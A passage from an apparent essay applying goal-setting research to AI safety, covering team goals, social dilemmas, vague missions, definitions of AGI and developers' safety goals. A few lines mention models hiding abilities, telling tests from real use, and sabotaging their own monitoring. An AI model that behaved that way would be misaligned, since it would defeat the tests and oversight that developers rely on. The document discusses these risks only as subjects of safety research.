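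The employees who helped set their goals also chose harder ones than supervisors assigned, which may explain their better performance. When later experimenters made assigned goals equally difficult, people generally did as well with them as with goals they had helped set. Participation improved performance in only one of five such studies, and the experimenters thought this was because participants had asked more questions and so understood the task better. That benefit could be greater in safety research, where researchers often know more than their managers about which goals make sense.

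*Relationships between goal clarity, participation in goal setting, and personality characteristics* (Arvey, Dewhirst and Boling, 1976) examined whether specific goals affected the job satisfaction of 271 scientists and engineers, rather than their output.

### Funders that tolerate early failure

Research funding offers evidence about actual scientific discoveries. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US funder, supports biomedical scientists for longer and gives them more freedom than the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. HHMI also tolerates early failure. The NIH reviews its grants more often, expects deliverables that scientists define in advance, and is less forgiving when they apply for renewal.

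Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared how the work of HHMI investigators and similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists changed over time. They gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records resembled those of the HHMI group. HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new lines of research. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

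This seems to favour the broad aim, since HHMI asks for less in advance and gets more in return. The blog Nintil, however, calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite. HHMI may be good at spotting scientists who are about to do their best work, and weighting by past achievements can't fully correct for that. Azoulay also doubts whether the approach would work as well on a larger scale.

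Even if HHMI's funding caused the whole difference, fixed deliverables might not explain the NIH scientists' results, because HHMI investigators also had more time and more secure support. HHMI investigators may have had specific goals too, since scientists who are free to choose a research programme will probably set some privately. They can abandon those goals when an experiment turns up something more interesting, and that freedom may matter more than having no specific goals.

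### Which safety work resembles which task?

None of these studies involved AI safety teams, so the matches in this table are inferences from how much people know about the method.

| Safety work | Is the method known? | Closest evidence | Suitable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an agreed set of tests on every new model | Yes | Logging trucks | Performance goal |
| Making a filter catch more attacks of a familiar type | Mostly | Air-traffic trainees who had studied the rules | Performance goal, once the team understands the filter |
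| Testing a new kind of AI agent for dangerous behaviour | Partly, and old methods may stop working | The phone company after deregulation | Learning goal first |
| Showing that a model is not hiding its abilities | No | Share-price predictions and research funding | Learning goal, with freedom to change direction |

The theory's prediction fits routine work best. If staff sometimes skip a test because they are busy, a goal of running every test before every release specifies exactly what to do, and they already know how to do it.

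Many targets fall between routine work and open research. Anthropic's plan for a misuse-detection system that can investigate with little or no human help includes a result and a date, so it is a performance goal. If engineers already know how to build the system, the date could help them finish it. If they don't, a goal such as "test four designs and find out why each one fails" might serve them better at first, even though it is a weaker public commitment.

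The phone simulation is an optimistic model of open research because its designers built in strategies that worked. A student who looked long enough could expect to find some of them. A team looking for ways to detect hidden abilities has no such assurance, and all six of its ideas might fail. A learning goal would still give the team a reason to try the sixth idea after five failures.

Seijts and Latham advise managers to set a performance goal once people have learned how to do the work, because a learning goal then wastes time. The air-traffic trainees were ready for a performance goal after about 40 minutes of practice rounds. A research manager has a harder decision, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take to find a method. The team may also have to start learning again after it finds one. A test for dangerous abilities that works on this year's model could fail on the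 next if that model can distinguish the test from ordinary use, much as the phone companies' best strategies lost their value after year 8.

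## Does it hold for teams, and for people whose goals conflict?

Specific goals help groups as well as individuals when everyone is working towards the same result, but they can do harm when members' personal goals compete with the group's. Most goal-setting experiments give one person one goal, but AI safety work usually involves several teams whose goals may conflict. For example, one team might be testing a model for dangerous abilities while another is trying to release it by the end of the month.

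### Group goals and personal goals

Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011) pooled the research on goals in groups in *The effect of goal setting on group performance*. Across 23 comparisons, groups with specific, difficult goals outperformed groups with nonspecific goals by an average d of 0.80 (± 0.35). Easy and moderately difficult goals also helped, but less.

Task complexity roughly halves the benefit for individuals, but Kleingeld and colleagues were surprised to find no such reduction for groups. The benefit also didn't depend on how much members relied on one another or whether they had helped set the goal. This is encouraging for safety targets, because safety work is complex and usually collaborative. But the analysis included only 49 effects in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between simple and complex tasks.

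The figure of 0.80 is at the top of the range for individuals, but this doesn't mean that groups gain more. Group averages vary less than individual scores because one member's bad day partly cancels another's good one. If four people work independently, the standard deviation of their average is half that of one person's score (for n people, it is smaller by a factor of √n). A goal that raises everyone's output by 0.4 individual standard deviations therefore produces a d of 0.4 when individuals are compared and 0.8 when four-person groups are compared.

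Personal goals within a group had much more varied effects. Group performance was much worse when members had goals for their own results (d = −1.75, from six effects), but it improved when their goals were to contribute as much as possible to the group's result (d = 1.20, from four effects).

Suppose four engineers are looking for weaknesses in a model, and each has a goal of finding ten. An engineer who discovers a productive method has a reason to keep it to herself until she has found her ten. If her goal is to help the team find forty, she has a reason to tell the others immediately.

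Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on only four and six effects. The positive one has a margin of ±1.03, so the true benefit could be anywhere from small to very large. Kleingeld and colleagues also note a "striking lack of recent field studies", so it is uncertain how well any of these results describe teams that work together for months.

### When a team has to learn

In the phone company simulation, individuals who faced an unfamiliar task did best with a specific learning goal. *Goal Setting in Teams* tested whether the same is true of groups, using 320 students in 80 teams of four. In a military simulation, each member guarded a quarter of a restricted area, destroying enemy forces and letting friendly ones through. Members could also tell teammates what they knew about an approaching force or destroy enemies in a teammate's quarter.

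After 90 minutes of training, each team received one of three goals. Some teams had to do their best to learn the task. Others had to learn six specific things, such as how to tell enemy forces apart and how to trade speed against accuracy. The rest had to reach scores that only the top 20 to 25 percent of earlier teams had reached.

The teams with a specific learning goal, which gave them six things to learn, did worst. They fell further behind in a harder version of the simulation, which had more forces to track, an uneven workload and enemies that the training hadn't covered. In that version, teams that shared information and helped one another more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.66), and the teams with the specific learning goal did less of this.

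The researchers suggest that the list of six things to learn narrowed people's attention and made them feel short of time, though they measured neither. A simpler explanation may be that nothing on the list concerned helping teammates, so a team could learn all six and still work as four individuals. A goal to find three ways of sharing the workload might have had the opposite effect. The researchers acknowledge that there are other ways to set a specific learning goal for a team.

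The experiment isn't evidence for vague goals in general. Teams with target scores beat the teams with six things to learn by nearly as much as the teams with the vague learning goal did, and no group had the usual vague goal of doing its best at the task itself. The result mainly complicates the case for learning goals in safety research. If one researcher's failed experiment could solve a colleague's problem, a goal that leads each of them to study a separate list of topics could slow the team down.

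### Towers that fall down

Vague goals succeeded more clearly in two tower-building experiments reported in *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance* (van Mierlo and Kleingeld, 2010). Groups received personal goals for the amount they built, a group goal, both kinds, or a nonspecific goal. Groups with only personal goals cooperated little and performed poorly. Groups with nonspecific goals cooperated and performed well, which surprised the researchers.

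Their analysis suggests two separate problems. Personal goals seem to have made members compete, and specific goals of any kind seem to have made them work faster and less accurately. A builder hurrying to meet a target may place a block carelessly and bring down the tower. Similarly, a safety team with a target of 50 tests a week might run them too hastily to notice a strange result.

Two of the three researchers who wrote the favourable meta-analysis also ran these experiments, and the meta-analysis appeared a year later. The tower result is therefore best treated as an exception to a generally positive pattern. It probably matters most for tasks where time is short and mistakes have serious consequences, such as safety testing just before a launch.

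Very difficult goals may also hurt performance in groups. *Shining lights and bad apples* (2014) studied 37 student groups and found that performance rose with goal difficulty up to a point, then fell. The sample is too small to locate that point reliably, but the finding conflicts with the idea that harder goals are always better.

### Greedy goals

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if they all do. Seijts and Latham (2000), in *The effects of goal setting and group size on performance*, created one by letting 274 people invest money in either a personal or a group account. Li, Drake and Chen (2025), in *The Mediation Effect of Effort Choices on the Goal Difficulty-Performance Relationship*, describe the choice as putting up to 25 cents into a group pool or keeping some of it as personal income.

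A hypothetical version shows why goals can cause trouble here. Three people each have 25 cents. Any money they put into a shared pool doubles, and all three split the total equally, including anyone who put in nothing.

| People who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 cents | – | 150 cents |
| 2 | 33 cents | 58 cents | 125 cents |
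| 1 | 17 cents | 42 cents | 100 cents |
| 0 | – | 25 cents | 75 cents |

Whatever the other two do, a person earns about 8 cents more by keeping the money. In general, if the pool multiplies contributions by m and n people share it equally, someone who contributes 25 cents gets back 25 × m/n cents. When m is greater than 1 but less than n, contributing raises the group's total earnings but lowers the contributor's own.

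Now suppose each person sets a personal goal. All three can reach 50 cents if they all contribute. A goal of 55 cents is just as specific and a little harder, but a person can reach it only by keeping their own money while both of the others contribute. If all three adopt it, each ends up with 25 cents. Strong commitment to such a goal and intelligent work toward it can therefore make the group do worse.

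Seijts and Latham found that groups earned more when members' personal goals were compatible with the assigned group goal than when members set themselves high goals that conflicted with it, which they call "greedy" goals. Groups also earned more when members were committed to the group goal and expected cooperation to be worthwhile. Cause and effect could run both ways, since people who expect others to contribute have more reason to commit themselves.

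People in groups of seven cooperated less than people in groups of three and were less committed to the group goal. Under the experiment's rules, someone who put 25 cents into the pool got back about 17 cents in a group of three but only about 7 in a group of seven. Seijts and Latham conclude that a social dilemma appears to be a "boundary condition" for group goals, meaning that the goals' usual benefit can't be relied on in such a dilemma.

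Changing the payments may restore it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, pairs of people converted letters into numbers, with a joint goal of either 50 or 110 combinations. If a pair reached its goal, each member received $5, and the one who had decoded more received another $7 while the other received another $3. Pairs that missed their goal received nothing. Participants could spend effort points on sharing information, on extra time for the task or on sabotaging their partner.

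The harder goal raised output by getting people who kept the same partner throughout to spend more time on the task, and by reducing sabotage among people whose partners changed. Nobody received a vague goal, so the experiment can't show that specificity helped. It does suggest that people competing for rewards will restrain themselves when they all lose by missing a difficult shared goal.

### Safety staff with a launch date

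Teams in these experiments usually had only one assigned goal, and *Goal Setting in Teams* acknowledges this about its own study. Safety staff work for companies that also want to launch products and earn revenue. We can only infer how conflicts between safety and these other goals affect their work.

Suppose a safety engineer has 40 working hours left before a launch. Launch preparation will take 30 hours, and a thorough safety test would take 20. If the launch has a date but the safety goal is only to "make the model safe", she can cut the test to 10 hours and still believe she did her best, whereas she would know if she had missed the launch date.

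Because a goal draws attention away from other tasks, the theory predicts that a specific launch goal will tend to crowd out a vague safety aim. This may be the best argument for specific safety targets at AI companies, because it holds even if the targets don't make anyone work harder. They would only have to stop safety from being the one goal that staff can lower without anyone noticing.

But a specific target wouldn't remove the conflict. If the engineer must complete a 20-hour test, she has 50 hours of work and 40 hours to do it in. Someone with authority has to postpone the launch, cut other work or assign another engineer. If nobody does, she will miss one of the goals or do both jobs badly, and her commitment to the safety target may fade once she realises her managers don't expect her to meet it.

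Her personal goals matter too. A bonus that depends only on launching by Friday gives her something like a greedy goal in the investment game. If nobody receives a bonus unless the model passes its safety test, her goal is closer to the joint goal in the decoding experiment. That arrangement would give the launch team a reason to help with the test, but also give everyone a reason to want an easy one.

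### Rival companies

Competition between developers resembles a social dilemma in some respects. They might all prefer that everyone take an extra three months to test each model. But a company that waits while its rivals release theirs could lose customers, and much of the added safety would benefit other people. A target such as "release the most capable model this year" is like the 55-cent goal, because only one company can reach it and several may take risks in trying.

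If so, specific safety targets inside one company may do little about the pressure from other companies. A safety team might meet all its targets and still fail to persuade the company to delay a launch. The finding that larger groups cooperate less is also discouraging, since each additional developer is another that might not wait.

The comparison is limited because participants in the investment game gained only a share of the pool from their own contribution, whereas a developer may profit directly from a safer model if customers prefer one that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. Developers can do that kind of work without cooperating with rivals. The dilemma is more serious for rare and catastrophic risks, because the victims would mostly be people who had never bought the product.

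Companies also have no experimenter to assign them a joint goal or withhold everyone's payment if they miss it. A government could do both by banning the release of any model that fails a required test. The decoding experiment offers a little support for such a rule, but it involved pairs of people competing for a few dollars.

### Vague goals in government agencies

Research on public agencies gives some idea of how vague goals work in real organisations. Like AI developers, many agencies have a broad public purpose, such as protecting the environment, that doesn't specify how much protection would be enough.

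*Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) divides goal ambiguity into four types. The definitions below follow a research review, *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023). The last column is an inference about how each type applies to AI companies.

| Type of ambiguity | What is unclear | In the case of "safe AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension | What the mission statement means | The words are simple, though people disagree about what counts as AGI |
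| Directive | What people should do to reach the goal | It names no actions |
| Evaluative | How to judge progress | It includes no measure |
| Priority | Which goal comes first | It doesn't settle whether a launch should wait for a safety test |

*Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) compared these types of ambiguity with responses to a 2000 survey of federal employees. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity had lower ratings for managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Agencies with more priority ambiguity had lower ratings for managerial effectiveness. The paper's summary of its findings doesn't mention any such link for mission comprehension ambiguity.

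If the same is true of AI companies, a grand, vague mission statement may do little harm by itself. The harm would come from not telling people what to do, how to judge their progress and what to put first. Budgets can provide some of this information. Cappellaro and colleagues cite research in which employees understood their organisation's goals better when its budget favoured some projects over others. A safety team can likewise learn a lot about its company's priorities from how much computing power the company gives it.

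Later studies had similar findings. Jung (2014), in *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs*, found that individual US federal programmes with vaguer targets, timelines and methods of evaluation had lower performance scores. *Navigating Ambiguity in Crisis* (2025), which used survey responses from 6,552 South Korean public employees in 2019 and 2020, found that ambiguous goals were more damaging after the Covid-19 pandemic began. This may be because people can rely on routine when a goal is vague, and a crisis takes that routine away. If so, vague goals could also be more damaging at AI companies, because their products and risks change every few months.

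None of these studies assigned goals at random, so the vagueness may not have caused the poor performance. An agency that issues passports can easily set a clear goal and will probably perform well by most measures, while an agency that tries to reduce poverty will struggle to do either. Chun and Rainey's first paper links ambiguity to competing demands on an agency and to the complexity of its policy problems. Their second paper controls for many other differences between agencies, but it is hard to control fully for how difficult an agency's job is.

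The performance measures are also a weakness. Employees who find their agency frustrating may give it low ratings on every question. Jung's study uses official assessments of programmes instead of employee surveys, but assessors who like clear targets might give higher scores to programmes that have them.

### The case for staying vague

Some researchers think vagueness can be useful. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is "not a sensible standard" for judging whether an organisation is effective. People in organisations have many goals, which often conflict, and an ambiguous statement lets them work together without first settling their differences. Eisenberg called the result "unified diversity".

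Cappellaro and colleagues trace a similar idea to the organisation theorist James March, who thought ambiguous goals make it easier to build coalitions. They describe a merger in which negotiators deliberately removed details about which services each site would provide, so that people would feel comfortable signing. A vague aim could help an AI company in the same way. One researcher may worry mainly about extinction and another about fraud, and both can join a company that promises "safe AGI". If the company promised to spend 80 percent of its safety budget on extinction risks, the researcher worried about fraud might go elsewhere.

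Vague visions may also help leaders launch major changes, according to three management scholars whose argument Social Science Space summarises in *Visionary Ambiguity and Strategic Change* (2012). *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a case study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency, argues that an organisation can use ambiguity to draw a range of creative responses from the people it deals with. That variety could be valuable in safety research, where nobody knows which approach will work.

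Eisenberg's third and less attractive advantage is that ambiguity helps powerful people keep their power, because they can reject any interpretation that threatens them. For example, a company accused of breaking a vague safety promise can always reply that it meant something else.

### A business school tries to become international

Agreeing on a vague goal is easier than acting on it, as a British business school found when it decided to become more international. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) followed the school for three years, interviewing staff and sitting in on meetings, for their paper *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*.

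Everyone could support the goal because each group interpreted it to suit itself. Senior academics took "international" to mean publishing in respected journals, which they already did, so they saw no need to change. Junior academics thought the school's international reputation would help their careers but wanted to spend their time on research. Administrators wanted student exchanges, and managers wanted prestige. One staff member admitted that "we haven't got a clue what it means to be an international school".

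The school's staff acted together only when the goal briefly had a narrow meaning. An accrediting agency had withheld full approval, partly because the teaching wasn't international enough, and planned to return in 2005. Staff developed partnerships with foreign schools and rehearsed their answers for the visit. Even academics who disliked the agency's definition of "international" took part. The school won its accreditation and moved on to the next external assessment, which was about research.

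Jarzabkowski and colleagues argue that the vague goal made this cooperation possible, because staff could help with the accreditation without giving up their own idea of what "international" meant. But staff didn't act together until they also had a specific result to reach, a date and an outside judge. The cooperation was shallow in places, since part of it was learning what to tell the assessors, and the academics' views changed little.

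This is a single case, and the researchers already knew some of the staff. But it suggests how a phrase like "safe AGI" could unite a company without changing what anyone does. Engineers who build safeguards, researchers who study deception and managers who want a reliable product could each conclude that they are already working towards it.

The agreement may not last, either. Abdallah and Langley (2014), in *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning*, studied a cultural organisation whose strategic plan used the word "relevance" often and in varied ways. They found that the ambiguity helped the organisation develop and change, but could also undermine the strategy over time and lead to repeated changes of direction.

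The effect of vagueness also depends on what is vague. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) describes a cooperative whose vague bylaws let members reinterpret its goals and make changes it needed to become solvent. Its vague job descriptions, however, made key positions unworkable and led to a crisis. By analogy, an AI company might cope with years of disagreement about what "safe AGI" means, but not with confusion on launch day about who has the authority to delay a release.

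## Can a whole field have a goal, and does "safe AGI" count as one?

"Safe AGI" is not a goal in Locke and Latham's sense. They define a goal as the aim of an action, usually a standard of performance to reach within a set time. The phrase contains no standard or deadline, and nobody has the authority to set them for everyone who works on AI.

A field can have a goal in a looser sense. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal as a state of the world that someone wants. They accept that goals can be vague or unspoken, and that a group can have one if it has some way of deciding what it wants. To reach its goal, the group must also keep observing its surroundings, deciding what to do next and acting. A company does this through its managers, tests and budgets. AI researchers as a whole share conferences and journals, but no organization decides for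 them, so "safe AGI" is at most a wish that many people share.

### Who holds the aim, and how would they know they had reached it?

The table compares the phrase with what goal-setting theory requires. The entries are inferences, since nobody has studied AI researchers in this way.

| What the theory requires | The whole field | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holds the goal | Researchers may adopt it, but nobody can assign it | Leaders can assign it to staff |
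| People are committed to it | Some are, and others reject it | Leaders can hire and reward people for it, though launches compete with it |
| It demands a certain level | No | No, unless the company adds one |
| It has a deadline | No | No, unless the company adds one |
| People get feedback | On particular models and dangers | The same, in more detail for its own models |

A company's leaders can tell staff to pursue "safe AGI", but they must write a more specific goal to tell staff how far there is to go. Staff then work towards that goal, and "safe AGI" is only the reason for it.

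Feedback is a problem both for field-wide goals and for "safe AGI" as a goal. A team that halves the rate at which its model deceives users has clearly made progress on deception. But whether the world is any closer to safe AGI also depends on what other companies released that month, who is using their models and how much the team's test missed. *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a December 2026 policy paper from Microsoft, describes companies and countries as running a race with "no clear finish line".

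A shared aim can be more specific than "safe AGI". In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C, and anyone can compare that limit with the temperature record. The aim therefore provides a specific target and regular feedback. Commitment is weaker, because each country decides how much to cut its emissions.

### What counts as AGI?

A field-level aim could be measurable if people agreed on what its words meant, but they don't agree on what "AGI" means. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, soon said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

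A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI. He replied that the term was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, 吴 reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026).

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list 19 accounts of AGI and related ideas. One is a test of whether a machine can walk into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. Others are more ambitious, such as the definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025) recall in *The Myth of AGI* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI.

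*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise recent definition. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with tests that psychologists use on people. The table compares this definition with three others.

| Whose definition | What it measures | When a system counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|
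| OpenAI's charter | Paid work | It outperforms humans at most economically valuable work |
| Researchers at Google DeepMind | How well a system performs, and over how wide a range of tasks | It reaches the "Competent" level, the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI |
| François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests | How efficiently a system learns new skills | Nobody can devise tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI |
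| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | It scores 100 percent |

These definitions can give opposite answers about the same system. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used six approaches to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. An approach based on task performance supported the claim, but Google DeepMind's levels, the psychological tests and Chollet's learning efficiency did not. The economic approach needed evidence about whether AI was replacing workers, and sceptics of the whole idea declined to give a yes or no. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so other judges or newer models might produce different answers, though the definitions would still measure different things.

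### Two attempts to put a number on AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities equal weight, so a system's overall score is the average of its scores on the ten:

AGI score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

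*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, published the same month, objects to the averaging because it treats abilities as interchangeable, so excellence in one can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks for nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 percent. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would instead give it zero. Zero might seem a little harsh, but 90 percent might seem much too generous for a system that needs a project explained again every day.

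Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is specific enough to serve as a goal, but nobody has to reach it by a set date. It also measures only ability. A system could score 100 percent and still be extremely dangerous, so even complete agreement on this definition of AGI would leave "safe" undefined.

OpenAI and Microsoft needed to settle what counted as AGI because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports from December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would require systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to check any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. In April 2026 they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence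 now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress.

The episode is evidence that a company can define "AGI" by a number and appoint someone to judge whether it has been reached when money depends on it. But the number was a poor proxy for general intelligence, since a very popular narrow product might also earn $100 billion. It also had nothing to do with safety, and it was meant to settle a contract, so we can learn little from it about how staff would respond to a measurable AGI goal.

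Disagreement over what "AGI" means may matter less to safety researchers than expected. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that alignment research can proceed without the label. For example, a team can test whether a model sabotages its own monitoring without deciding whether the model is an AGI. The definition matters when a duty or right depends on AGI having arrived, as in the Microsoft contract.

### What counts as safe?

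People also disagree about which dangers "safe" should cover. Microsoft's paper combines two in its call for measures to "prevent AI misuse and keep humans in control". It recommends checking customers' identities to prevent misuse, with stricter checks where the risk is higher. It also recommends that governments test the most advanced models before release.

"Loss of control" also has several meanings. Chin and colleagues found that most writers use it for AI that escapes human oversight, often without defining control. Developers look for different warning signs. Meta focuses on whether people can still understand and oversee its systems, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

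Chin and colleagues propose a broader meaning of "loss of control", in which people are in control when they can set goals and reliably achieve them. If AI disrupted the food supply badly enough, people could lose control in this sense without any AI taking control. By this definition, systems far below superintelligence can already cause a loss of control.

Other researchers are more concerned with harm AI is doing now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to systems that predict which defendants will reoffend or where crime will occur, and write that people often deploy such tools despite weak evidence. Hanna and Bender argue that talk of AGI helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. If they are right, promising that a future AGI will be safe could distract people from the harm existing products do.

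A model can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in another. A hiring model might follow its operator's instructions and refuse to help anyone build a weapon, but rank women below equally qualified men. It would do well on control and misuse but badly on present harms. A model that obeys every user is under control in a narrow sense, but it is open to misuse because it also obeys thieves.

Each safety concern can produce specific targets. One team could aim to verify the identity of every customer with access to a dangerous capability, another to catch 95 percent of a model's attempts at sabotage, and a third to make a hiring model's error rates equal for men and women. None of these would make AI "safe" in general. To combine them into a single goal, someone would have to decide how much each danger matters, which depends on values as much as on measurement.

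### The case against a single goal for AI research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term AGI creates an "illusion of consensus". People hear the word so often that they assume they agree on what it means and on what researchers should be trying to build, so they don't argue openly about which goal to pursue. Developers settle the details, and outsiders may believe that a system achieves one goal when it achieves another.

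Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that vague claims are hard to refute. A researcher who says that a new model is "a step towards AGI" hasn't said what result would prove them wrong. Money and prestige can then determine which goals the field pursues. They give the example of OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work, which they say reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones.

They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many of them at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. For example, companies and governments could divide computing power more evenly among different approaches instead of using most of it to pursue AGI.

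Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for specific goals sounds like goal-setting theory, but their argument is conceptual and doesn't rest on goal-setting experiments. They value specificity mainly because it lets everyone understand a goal well enough to judge whether it is worth pursuing, while Locke and Latham value it because it lets people know whether they have reached the goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also don't ask for difficult goals, so a field could follow their advice, choose easy targets and gain little of the benefit that Locke and Latham describe.

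Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if researchers must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This goal is no more specific than "safe AGI", and people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. The suggestion makes more sense as a way of choosing goals, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to help decide what counts as a benefit.

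### Does a shared aim bring people together?

Supporters of AGI as a research goal can reply that a grand aim attracts people who would ignore a list of targets. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, recalls that people in the 1990s thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about "real thinking machines". Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that AGI became a rallying term for the few who wanted to build them anyway.

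Brockman gives a similar account of his career in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. As a young programmer, he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper and was inspired by the idea of a machine that could learn to solve problems nobody knew how to solve. By 2015 he thought that helping AI go "slightly better" would be the best use of his career. A numerical target probably would not have had the same effect on him, though he also says he took the field seriously because so many of his smartest friends had joined it.

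Large aims also attract money. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which criticizes the term, Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in 2023 was intended partly to provide the funding and infrastructure to achieve AGI.

The evidence that the aim coordinates people is weaker. According to the Huxiu article, researchers settled on the name "AGI" around 2002 in discussions that included Shane Legg, who suggested it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Legg later co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, while Yudkowsky became famous for warning about AI's dangers. Both were drawn to the same discussions by the idea, but they didn't adopt the same plan. Strategic ambiguity has the same strength and weakness within a single organisation.

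A company can also recruit people with a vague aim and then give them specific goals. Someone can join because of "safe AGI" and spend the next month on a measurable problem in the company's monitoring system. So the reply is a good reason to keep the phrase, but not to manage people with it.

### Could the field become precise too early?

Another objection is that a field might choose a specific goal before it understands the problem and spend years pursuing the wrong thing. The disputes over the average of ten abilities and the $100 billion threshold show that an exact definition can easily leave out something important. Even a well-designed test can be hard to interpret. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The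 organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system is AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. Meanwhile, industry invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. An exact, field-wide target for expert systems would probably have made that mistake worse.

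But this is an argument against having only one specific goal. If different teams pursue different goals, some can be wrong without misdirecting the whole field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend this, but make an exception for problems such as climate change, where people may need to agree on a single goal to act together. Someone who thinks competing developers are creating a similar emergency could accept most of their argument and still want one shared safety goal, as long as it was more specific than "safe AGI".

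Some researchers would keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Google DeepMind's proposal divides progress into levels and links each level to the new risks it brings. That could help safety because a developer could state which safeguards it must have before its models reach the next level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond that people usually want AGI as a goal because it offers the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to fix. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids these problems.

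### Is "do your best" a fair model of a field-level aim?

The do-your-best condition reasonably approximates the situation of a safety team whose manager says only "make this model as safe as you can". The team has a particular model to work on, a manager who wants the result and usually a release date, but its members, like the participants in the experiments, have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

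Goal-setting experiments are a poor model of "safe AGI" as the aim of a field. In an experiment, people given a vague goal do the same task as people given a specific one, and the experimenter scores both groups in the same way. Researchers who pursue "safe AGI" choose different tasks, such as studying deception, cyberattacks or unfair hiring decisions. Their work has no common score, so no one can show that they did worse than they would have with a specific goal.

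Participants in goal-setting experiments have also already joined the study when they are given a goal. The experiments therefore can't detect whether a goal influences who becomes an AI researcher, what they study and who funds the work, which may be the main effects of a field-level aim.

Individual researchers may still need specific goals, because in goal-setting theory a do-your-best goal seems to improve performance little more than no goal at all. They could have such goals even if the field never agreed on what "safe AGI" means.

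## What became of the specific safety goals AI developers set themselves?

Anthropic has published the fullest record. In February 2026 it set itself eight safety goals with target dates. By October 19 it had declared four complete and retired one, and the other three were not yet due. Anthropic both chose the goals and judged the results, so this is only weak evidence that specific goals made its models safer. OpenAI set a much harder goal in 2023 and broke up the team responsible for it within a year.

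### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The early versions relied on if-then commitments. Once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

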